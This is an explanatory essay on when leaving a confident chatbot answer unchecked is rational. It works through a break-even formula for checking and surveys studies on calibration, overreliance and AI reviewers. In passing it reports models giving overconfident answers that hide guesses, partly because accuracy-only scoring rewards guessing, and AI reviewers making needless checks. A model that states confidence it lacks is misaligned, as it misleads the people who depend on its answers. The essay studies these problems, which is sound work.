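# When leaving a confident AI answer unchecked is rational and when it is overreliance

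## The question and the terms it needs

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers are just as fluent, so users have to decide whether to check each one. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term *overreliance* for accepting answers too readily. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 39 respondents never checked chatbot answers, 14 always did, and the other 94.7% checked some of the time. Most people, then, already choose which answers to check, and how confident an answer sounds is one of the few cues they have.

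In August 2025, Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her partner missed a flight to Puerto Rico. She had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa. NDTV reported that it answered "no", and the couple relied on that answer when they booked flights and hotels. Spanish citizens can visit the United States and its territories without a visa, but only if they first obtain an online travel authorisation called an ESTA, which the couple didn't have. "I always do research, but I asked ChatGPT, and it said no," Caldass said in a video from the airport, which Ata quotes in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*.

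Caldass didn't know how the trip would turn out when she booked, so the outcome alone doesn't show that she made a mistake. To judge her decision, we would want to know how often ChatGPT's answers about entry rules are wrong or incomplete when they are as flat as that one, and whether flat answers are more likely to be right than hesitant ones. We would also want to know how long it would have taken her to open the US government's page on entry requirements, whether she would have noticed the ESTA there, and how much money she stood to lose. Someone idly wondering about a holiday next year could ask the same question, get the same "no", skip the same check and lose nothing.

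The "no" was also a correct answer to the question she typed, and the damage came from what it left out. For someone deciding whether to check, an omission like that is as much an error as a false statement, since acting on the answer goes wrong either way. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, instead acted on a false answer about whether he needed a visa and missed his conference, according to OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025).

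### Checking, reliance and trust

*Checking*, or verification, is any step that takes time or effort and could reveal an error in an AI answer before someone uses it. Opening the official page on entry rules would have been a check. Other checks include redoing a calculation, clicking through to the sources under an answer, and asking someone who knows. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists several such habits and treats the time and mental effort they take as a burden on users. Glancing over an answer to see whether it reads well takes almost no effort, but it isn't much of a check, because a reader who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to find an error that way. An error that is still in the answer when someone uses it, such as the missing ESTA, is a *missed error*.

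Using AI and checking it are separate choices. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users three options at each task: do it alone, accept the AI's answer without checking, or use the AI and verify its answer. The third option can reduce overreliance without reducing the use of AI. Caldass, for example, could have asked ChatGPT and then spent five minutes confirming the answer, without going back to doing all the research herself.

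*Reliance* is acting on an AI answer, whereas *trust* is something a person feels or believes. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust usually leads to reliance, but a person can have either without the other. A traveller with one minute left at the check-in desk may distrust a chatbot but still act on its answer because she has no other source. Another may trust it completely but still open the official page because her employer insists on it. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, warns against treating people's trust ratings as evidence about whether they relied on the AI when they should have.

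### Relying too much and relying too little

*Overreliance* is relying on AI more than is warranted. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, deferring to the system even though she has the expertise not to. The paper also defines overreliance as behaviour, distinct from trust.

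Most of the difficulty is in defining "warranted". Researchers disagree about whether to judge reliance by how the answer turned out or by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand, a distinction Fok and Weld draw in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Caldass may have overrelied by one standard but not by the other.

*Appropriate reliance* is relying on AI as much as the available information, the costs and the stakes justify, neither more nor less. A person could appropriately act on an unchecked answer about a film's release date, and also appropriately open the official page before paying for flights. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, gives a narrower definition: people rely appropriately when they accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. This describes the desired result, but a person can't follow it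 as guidance if she doesn't yet know which outputs are correct, and she would have to check to find out. The wider definition at least refers to things she can estimate before she acts. The field has not settled on either definition, and Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance.

The aim is older than chatbots. It comes from research on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers, where Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used *misuse* for overreliance on a machine and *disuse* for rejecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See later advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. They call that match "calibration", which can be confusing because most writing about language models uses the same word for a property of the model's own confidence.

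### What confidence is, and what it can tell a reader

*Stated confidence* is how much certainty an answer expresses, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("probably", "I think"). Many answers contain neither, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that readers tend to take an unqualified statement as a confident one. The bare "no" that Caldass received therefore counts as high stated confidence.

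*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. The test in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Overconfidence* is miscalibration in which stated confidence is higher than accuracy.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten unrelated questions and each answer comes back marked "90% sure". If the chatbot is well calibrated, about nine of the answers should be right. If only six are right, the chatbot looks overconfident, but ten answers are too few to be certain. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would get exactly nine right in only about 39% of such batches, and it would get six or fewer right by chance in roughly one batch in eighty. Calibration describes how often answers are right over a long run, and most users never see that many answers with the correct ones marked.

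Even with good calibration, she knows that about one answer in ten is wrong but not which one, because all ten carry the same confidence number. The numbers lack *discrimination* (psychologists often call it sensitivity), which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers are. A chatbot discriminates well if it expresses much less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction between knowing the average error rate and knowing which particular answers are wrong.

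Three invented chatbots, each answering ten questions, show how the two properties come apart.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Answers that are right | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | Nine | Good | None |
| 90% on all ten | Six | Overconfident | None |
| 99% on six, 90% on four | The six marked 99% | Overconfident | Perfect |

The chatbot in the bottom row gives badly inflated confidence scores, since every answer it marks 90% is wrong, but a reader who had noticed the pattern would know exactly which four answers to check. The well-calibrated chatbot in the top row doesn't help her choose which answers to check, but its scores accurately reflect the risk of error in each answer, which she may use to decide whether checking is worthwhile at all. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads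 a user to misread the confidence score, while a complete lack of discrimination makes the score uninformative.

### Two views of a confident answer

Some people hold that a model's confidence is never a reason to check its answers less, mainly because language models' answers sound surer than their accuracy warrants. OpenAI takes roughly this position in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, where it warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and advises users to verify quotes, data and technical information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from which they had removed the key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. They concluded that when models answered instead of asking for the missing detail, the wording did not reveal that the answer was a guess. One explanation they cite is that developers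 often score models on accuracy alone, which gives no credit for "I don't know" and so rewards guessing.

If this is right, someone in Caldass's position reads meaning into a tone that would have been much the same if the answer had been wrong. Passi and colleagues observe that people often treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, partly because properly evaluating it takes effort. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people open sources, because heavy reliance with little checking may signal overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. They expect the problem to persist as models improve, because errors become rarer but appear in more convincing answers and are harder to catch.

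Other people start from the effort that checking takes. Someone who checks every answer as thoroughly as if she had never asked has gained little by asking. On this view, the right amount of checking varies with the task. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) applies this idea to teaching. Students should check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory, because these are often invented. For other output, they should match their checking to how often the tool fails at the task. On this account, students who check everything equally waste time and don't learn to tell risky answers from safe ones.

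The time spent checking AI answers is easy to overlook because it comes in small amounts. *Alignment Debt* points out that most research on trust and verification has dealt with fields like medicine and law, where errors have obviously serious consequences, and less with how routine checks add up in everyday use. Someone who spends ten minutes a day confirming correct answers, on matters where an error would have done her no harm, loses about sixty hours a year. That loss doesn't get into the newspapers the way a traveller's missed flight does.

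The two camps disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's advice to check "important information" already ties the amount of checking to the stakes, and the case for economical checking doesn't require anyone to treat a confident tone as proof. They disagree about whether confidence is a reason to check less. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It recommends using confidence to allocate verification effort, but never as a guarantee of truth. It also cautions that a displayed score can falsely reassure people, especially when they use a model on material unlike what researchers tested it on.

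That suggests users should let a model's confidence reduce their checking when it is calibrated, and ignore it when it isn't. Skipping a check would then be wrong only when the model's confidence is miscalibrated, and researchers could settle the dispute by measuring calibration. Is calibration enough to decide when skipping a check is rational?

Taken strictly, the claim is that skipping a check on a confident answer from a calibrated model is never a mistake. But one in ten of the answers that such a model marks "90% sure" is still wrong. Whether a traveller can accept that risk depends on how much effort a check takes and what she stands to lose, because at some error rate checking becomes worth the effort. The converse, that skipping a check is a mistake whenever the model is overconfident, is a separate claim and needs its own defence. If answers marked 99% are right 97% of the time,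 the model is overconfident, but someone who only wants to know when a film came out still has little reason to look it up. Caldass had only one word, with no percentage whose calibration could be assessed. To judge whether she should have checked it, we need to know how much she could infer from that word about the chance of an error.

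## When a check is worth its cost

Checking an answer always takes time, but it helps only if the answer is wrong and the check finds the error. A reader deciding whether to check has to weigh a small, certain loss of time against a larger, uncertain loss from relying on a wrong answer. She needs five quantities to make that comparison.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being wrong (its *error rate*), given everything the user knows about it, including how confident it sounds. A check takes k minutes and finds an error, if there is one, with probability s (the *catch rate*). She spends R minutes fixing an error she finds and loses L minutes later on to an error she misses. We could measure k, R and L in money instead of minutes, as long as all three use the same unit.

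If she doesn't check, she can expect to lose p·L. If she does check, she pays k for certain. She also pays R if there is an error and she finds it, which has probability p·s, and she still pays L if there is an error and she misses it, which has probability p·(1 − s). Checking is cheaper overall when

p · s · (L − R) > k

The left-hand side is the chance of catching an error, multiplied by what she saves by catching it early. Rearranging gives the *break-even error rate*:

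p* = k / (s · (L − R))

She should check if the error rate p is above the threshold p* and skip the check if p is below it. When L is barely larger than R, p* can exceed 100%, and then no error rate would justify the check.

The rule assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. It counts only the losses she considers, which may leave out losses to other people. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 minutes as no worse than a certain loss of ten minutes. Someone who couldn't bear the large loss should start checking at a lower error rate than p*.

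Meteorologists have for about a century used a simpler version of the rule above, with a perfect catch rate and no repair cost. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces it to Ångström in 1922. In this version, a person can either pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give an example where protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the person should buy it whenever the forecast probability of bad weather is above 10%.

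### One check at three levels of stakes

Suppose a check means opening a source and reading the relevant passage. It takes two minutes (k = 2) and finds 80% of errors (s = 0.8), and fixing an error takes five minutes (R = 5). Only the loss from a missed error is left to vary.

If a missed error would take up ten minutes of her time, perhaps because she would have to write to a friend and correct herself, p* is 2 / (0.8 × 5), or 50%. It falls to 2 / (0.8 × 55), or about 4.5%, if the error would lead to an hour of rework, and to 2 / (0.8 × 995), or 0.25%, if it would take up 1,000 minutes, about two working days. So the two-minute check is worth doing when there is a 1% chance of a 1,000-minute error, but not when there is a 40% chance of a ten-minute one.

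Suppose a chatbot marks its answers "98% sure" but only 85% of them are right. A reader who trusts that number expects 2% of the answers to be wrong, when 15% are.

| Loss from a missed error | Break-even error rate | Best choice if 2% are wrong | Best choice if 15% are wrong | Average minutes lost per answer by believing 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | Skip | Skip | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 4.5% | Skip | Check | 4.6 |
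| 1,000 minutes | 0.25% | Check | Check | 0 |

The chatbot's overconfidence only does harm when the loss is an hour. The break-even rate then lies between the error rate she believes and the true one, so she skips a check she should do. When the loss is ten minutes, she would skip the check even if she knew the true error rate. When it is 1,000 minutes, she checks anyway, because even a 2% error rate is eight times the break-even rate.

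With these numbers, that happens whenever a missed error would lose her between about 22 and 130 minutes. A chatbot that marked the same answers "90% sure" would still be overconfident, but it would lead her to the wrong choice only if the loss were between about 22 and 30 minutes.

A well-calibrated chatbot's answers can still be worth checking. If its "98% sure" answers are right 98% of the time, a reader who would lose 1,000 minutes to a wrong answer loses an average of 20 minutes per answer if she skips the check and about six if she does it. Good calibration lets her work out p from the stated confidence, but she still has to compare p with p*.

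An underconfident chatbot leads readers to check when they shouldn't. If it marks answers "85% sure" and 98% of them are right, a reader who would lose an hour to a wrong answer will check needlessly and lose 1.1 minutes per answer, compared with the 4.6 she lost by believing the overconfident chatbot. In this model, a needless check never wastes more than the two minutes it takes, but wrongly skipping a check can lose her up to 13 minutes on average, when a wrong answer would lose her just under 130 minutes.

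### Which answers the error rate is about

Factories have faced the same choice with parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that a firm should usually inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts is above the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of repairing the finished product, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker. Testing a circuit cost 30 cents and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the firm tested all 60 circuits in each television, which wasted nearly $18 per set.

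Deming's rule depends on a condition that AI answers often fail to meet. Papadakis, who worked on inspection in manufacturing, stresses that the process must be continuously monitored and that no batches made while it was malfunctioning may reach the inspector. Otherwise, the average defect rate is a poor guide to whether a particular part is defective. A chatbot's error rate can similarly differ between topics, such as film releases and visa rules. If 3% of all its answers are wrong, the rate for visa rules could still be 20%, and a traveller who used the overall figure for p would skip a check she needed.

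The firm that stops full inspection must also keep sampling enough parts to know that the defect rate hasn't changed. A reader would have to learn from experience how many correct answers she needs to see before she can stop checking. Papadakis describes several factories where the defect rate never fell far enough for full inspection to end.

### How thorough a check should be

So far the reader has only chosen whether to do a single check. In practice she can also choose how thoroughly to check, from glancing at one source to spending half an hour on five. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for this choice in chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. Moving to a stronger check is worthwhile only if the extra cost is less than the loss from a missed error, multiplied by the probability that the incoming work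 contains an error and by the extra share of errors the stronger check catches.

The rule also lowers the value of a check to account for errors that the next agent makes by itself, since checking its input can't prevent those. Similarly, a person might confirm a figure and then mistype it into her spreadsheet. If most errors arise after the check, even a perfect check is worth little.

Suppose the reader in the example can also choose a ten-minute check that finds 95% of errors. It takes eight minutes longer than the quick check and catches 15 percentage points more of the errors. With 1,000 minutes at stake and the same repair time, the longer check is worth the extra time if the error rate is above about 5.4%. A reader who believes the overconfident chatbot will stop at the quick check, although the true error rate of 15% justifies the thorough one, and will lose an average of about 14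 minutes per answer. The table above therefore understates the harm of overconfidence at high stakes, where the reader still checks but may not check thoroughly enough.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) replaces the set of checks with a continuous search, using a law from wartime research on search. Under this law, a reader takes an average of κ minutes to find an error if there is one, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the reader has already looked. After V minutes, the catch rate is 1 − e^(−V/κ).

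Each further minute of search has a 1/κ chance, roughly, of turning up an error that is still there. The minute is worth spending as long as the probability that the answer contains an unfound error, multiplied by (L − R)/κ, is more than one. That probability starts at p and falls as she searches without success or fixes what she finds. She should plan to stop when it has fallen to

p* = κ / (L − R)

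and getting there takes κ · ln(p/p*) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is already below p* at the start, she shouldn't search at all.

In the running example, a search that finds 80% of errors in two minutes has a κ of about 1.24 minutes. If a missed error loses the reader ten minutes, the break-even error rate p* is about 25%, and she should accept answers that are wrong 15% of the time without checking them. If it loses her an hour, p* is 2.3% and she should search the same answers for 2.4 minutes. If it loses her 1,000 minutes, p* is 0.12% and she should search for about six. These break-even rates are lower than before because she can now stop after the first few seconds, when a search finds errors fastest.

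A better chatbot therefore doesn't lead to fewer missed errors, as long as its answers are still worth checking. With 1,000 minutes at stake, a reader whose chatbot is wrong 15% of the time searches for six minutes and misses an error in about one answer in 800. If the error rate fell to 1.5%, she would search for about three minutes and miss just as many. The rate of missed errors stays at p* until the chatbot's own error rate drops below p*. Lijo points out that going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, provided p* is below 0.1%. While the chatbot's error rate is above p*, a developer could reduce missed errors by making errors quicker to find, for example by showing sources.

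### Why underrating the error rate costs more

The same model puts a price on believing a false error rate. Suppose the true rate is m times what the reader thinks it is. If she still checks a little, she misses m times as many errors as she should, and the net loss per answer is

κ · (m − 1 − ln m)

The chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time when it is "98% sure" has an m of 7.5. With 1,000 minutes at stake, a reader who believes it searches for about 3.4 minutes instead of six. She saves 2.5 minutes of searching but loses a little over eight to the extra errors she misses, so she is about 5.6 minutes worse off. If an hour is at stake, she doesn't search at all and loses about 4.7 minutes, close to the 4.6 from the single check.

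Overrating the error rate does less harm than underrating it. If she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, she saves 2.3κ minutes of searching but loses 9κ to extra missed errors, for a net loss of 6.7κ. If she thinks they are ten times more common than they are, she searches for an extra 2.3κ minutes and saves 0.9κ through fewer missed errors, for a net loss of 1.4κ. The losses differ because search time changes with the logarithm of the believed error rate, while missed errors grow or shrink by the same factor as her misjudgment. Searching more can only remove the few errors that were getting through before, while searching less can let through many times that number.

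Lijo concludes that anyone who has to be wrong about a model should be wrong "in the paranoid direction". This is good advice for someone who gets answers worth checking and can't find out the true error rate. It is weaker as a general policy, because the full loss of 6.7κ applies only if the true error rate is more than ten times p*. Closer to p*, the trusting reader just skips the check, and her maximum loss is smaller.

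Several of these results also depend on the assumed search law. Real searches may start fast and then slow down, because the obvious errors turn up early, or they may start slowly while the reader gets familiar with a source. Lijo tried one curve of each kind. The logarithmic formula for checking time did not hold for either, and the rate of missed errors no longer stayed constant as the model improved. Letting the reader stop as soon as she finds one error changed the results less. The rate of missed errors was 0.84% when the model was wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it was wrong 30% of the time.

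Lijo proves the weaker claim that, under any search curve, a reader who underrates the error rate spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and misses at least as many errors. The exact figures, such as 6.7κ versus 1.4κ, are only as reliable as the exponential law used to calculate them.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo then tested some of the predictions using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reader. The model reviewed short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed from July 2026 onwards, after the model's developers had collected its training data, so it couldn't know them already. Each brief was either fully correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as a number from the previous period or one with two digits swapped.

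The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. A full check therefore came to 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. The experiment consisted of 540 separate sessions.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but overall 96% of reviews included either no lookups or all nine. At 2%, three in four reviews included no lookups. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost nearly the same, 54% of reviews covered every line. At 10% and above, all of them did.

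This is closer to Deming's all-or-none rule than to the gradual increase that the search model predicts. A partial check would have been slightly better at low error rates, because one lookup was enough to catch about a third of the planted errors. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have saved less than a minute per draft at a 2% error rate and about four minutes at 5%, compared with the better option of checking everything or nothing, so the reviewer's crude approach lost little time.

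Lijo also told the reviewer in its instructions that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% of the 40 drafts did. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs. With the true rate for the same drafts, it made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figure remained. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes per draft to missed errors, using the time values in the instructions.

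The false rate led to missed errors because it stopped the reviewer from checking. Whenever the reviewer opened a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. Warning the reviewer didn't help much. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the 40 briefs.

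The experiment tested one AI model and no people. The reviewer had every cost in its instructions and did the arithmetic they implied. The false number was also a claim about the drafter's record, which differs from a confident tone in the draft. People seldom know k or L so exactly, and they may respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to how much effort a check takes and how much is at stake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one study, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was 50 cents.

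Making errors easier to see also had a large effect. In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted in blue the places where the AI's path went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw the highlights accepted a wrong suggestion. Both results are in the direction the break-even rule implies, with more checking when L is higher or k is lower. But the studies compared conditions without working out how much checking would have been best, so participants may still have checked too little or too much.

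### What the consultants' errors would have to cost

Sometimes researchers know how much time people saved and how many more errors they made, but not how much is lost per error. They can then calculate how large that loss would have to be to cancel out the time saved. In the running example, if 15% of answers are wrong, a two-minute check breaks even when a missed error wastes about 22 minutes.

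Lijo does the same with an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case and asked them to recommend the brand with the most growth potential. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the conclusion. The researchers chose it because the April 2023 version of GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training on how to use it.

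| Group | Correct recommendations | Average time | Minutes saved | Accuracy lost | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.8 | 13.9 points | About 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 with training | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 11.5 | 24.5 points | About 47 minutes |

Lijo calculates the final column by dividing the minutes saved by the extra share of wrong answers. Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes of work. A company that invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than that. Someone practising on old cases might lose less, and in that case the faster, less accurate method would have been better for her.

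The calculation compares working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't directly show that the consultants checked too little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants tended to rely on the AI too much. Lijo's model allows another explanation, because people who know the true error rate will also check very little if little depends on the answer, and a wrong recommendation to a fictional company harms nobody. The consultants did have something to lose, since the bottom 5% of performers forfeited a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. But the published data can't show whether misplaced trust or low stakes explains their reliance on the AI. An experiment could distinguish the two by varying the stakes or telling some participants how often the AI gets this kind of case wrong.

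### Checking too much

Most studies of overreliance count the errors that people let through, and by that measure more checking always looks better. The break-even rule also counts the time spent on checks that weren't worth doing. In one part of Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs with no planted errors. The reviewer, which had no information about Haiku's record, checked every line and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger one write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

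The reviewer couldn't have known that in advance, so its caution may have been reasonable. A cleaner test has to state all the probabilities and costs, so that a needless check is a mistake given the information available at the time. Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 such scenarios in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. In each, an AI model works with partners who sometimes fail and makes three decisions in a row, and the researchers can calculate the best choice at each step.

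In 74 of the scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two partners. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. Of the seven models that Chu and Huang evaluated, only GPT-5.6 Sol never bought a test in those 32 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test of a junior researcher's work cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later losses by 0.046, and every model except Sol bought it.

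Of the models' 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have changed what the model ought to do next. Most of the unnecessary tests were therefore not misjudged close calls. Similarly, a passenger who looks up the entry rules after her plane has taken off may learn that the chatbot was wrong, but if she can no longer do anything about it, finding the error does not reduce her loss. In the formula, L and R are then equal, so no error rate makes the check worthwhile.

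The scenarios are artificial, and each model went through each one only once. They also test how AI models treat their partners, so they don't show how often people overcheck. But they show that the same model can check too much in some scenarios and too little in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 21 of the unnecessary tests, and it also skipped the test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was the best choice. Telling it to test more would have helped in those eight scenarios but led to more unnecessary tests in others.

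## What a check catches and what it can spoil

If Caldass had asked ChatGPT a second time whether Spaniards need a visa for Puerto Rico, it would probably have said "no" again, since that is correct, and she would still have missed her flight. She needed a check that could bring up the ESTA, such as reading the official list of everything a visitor must have. Repeating the question had a catch rate of about zero, and a check that catches nothing isn't worth doing, however large the possible loss.

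The running example assumed that a two-minute look at a source finds 80% of errors. Real catch rates vary widely, and many are much lower.

### What sets the catch rate

A check needs something to compare the answer with and a reader who can make the comparison. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. An invented statute is easy to expose because a search won't find it, but a real statute that doesn't apply is harder to catch, because the reader will find it and has to know enough law to see that it doesn't settle her question. For this reason, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish trying to verify an answer from detecting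 the error.

People can put effort into a check that is unlikely to find the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that set off no warning. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that didn't test the broken part or because they saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

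A check that targets the right thing can still fail if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the answer. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages and write their own tests. Even when those tests covered every requirement, the code passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when coverage was partial. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write a test for it that expects the wrong result.

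### Asking a model to check a model

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. It found 28% of the errors when it reviewed its work in the same session, and 27% in a fresh session where it saw only the finished text. A second review in the same session found 23%. About two thirds of the fresh session's findings matched no planted error, although some may have been real faults.

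AI reviewers can do better than this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The tool found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also checked 316 problems it had flagged and found that 263 were genuine.

A second model is not a fully independent check, even if it comes from a different company, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models had highly correlated errors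 even when they came from different companies. The accurate chatbots a careful reader would pick for a second opinion are therefore among the least independent.

Newer results also show that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In Manrique and colleagues' test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and about 75% for the average model, so a second opinion can still help a reader with a mediocre chatbot. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models making numerical estimates erred on the same questions in the same direction, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of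 GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The models in the Colombian test answered from memory. A chatbot that opens the current statute can be a far better check, because it uses evidence that the original answer may have lacked.

A human reader isn't fully independent either once she has seen the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's leading answers made them more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect AI support affected people's judgments of defendants in simulated cases. A reader who can work out her own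 answer before looking at the chatbot's avoids this problem, but she loses much of the time she hoped to save.

### When a check spoils a right answer

The basic rule assumed that a check never does harm. In practice, a reader may open an outdated page, misread a table or believe a second chatbot that is wrong, and so replace a right answer with a wrong one. Call the probability of this f. She then spends R minutes on a needless correction and loses L minutes to the error she has introduced. This can only happen if the original answer was right, which has probability 1 − p, so a check is worthwhile when

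p · s · (L − R) > k + (1 − p) · f · (L + R)

The break-even error rate becomes

p* = (k + f · (L + R)) / (s · (L − R) + f · (L + R))

The table applies this to the two-minute check from the running example, with an f of 2%.

| Loss from a missed error | Break-even rate if checks spoil nothing | Break-even rate if they spoil 2% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 53% |
| 60 minutes | 4.5% | 7.3% |
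| 1,000 minutes | 0.25% | 2.7% |

Spoiled answers matter most when the stakes are high. A larger L increases both the benefit of catching an error and the harm of introducing one. As L grows, the break-even rate now falls towards f / (s + f), which is about 2.4% here, rather than towards zero. If a chatbot's answers are wrong less often than that, this check does more harm than good however much is at stake.

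When a well-calibrated chatbot is "98% sure" and a missed error would waste 1,000 minutes of the reader's time, a check that spoils nothing saves her about 14 minutes per answer. If f is 2%, the same check leaves her almost six minutes worse off, which reverses the earlier result.

She doesn't have to give up checking, though. The check will disagree with about 3.6% of these answers, and more than half of those answers will be right. If she spends another ten minutes on each disagreement before changing anything, and this always settles which answer is right, the extra work averages about 20 seconds per answer. She then again saves nearly 14 minutes. When a check contradicts a usually reliable chatbot, there is good reason to look further before switching answers.

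Spoiling matters most for quick, weak checks. Suppose asking a model to review its answer takes 30 seconds and catches 27% of errors. With an hour at stake, the break-even error rate is 3.4%, lower than for the two-minute check. If the review also spoils 2% of right answers, the break-even rate rises to 11%. Song cites earlier work in which models asked to correct themselves sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

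### Sources, explanations and warnings

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on what helps people catch errors. The 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

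| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
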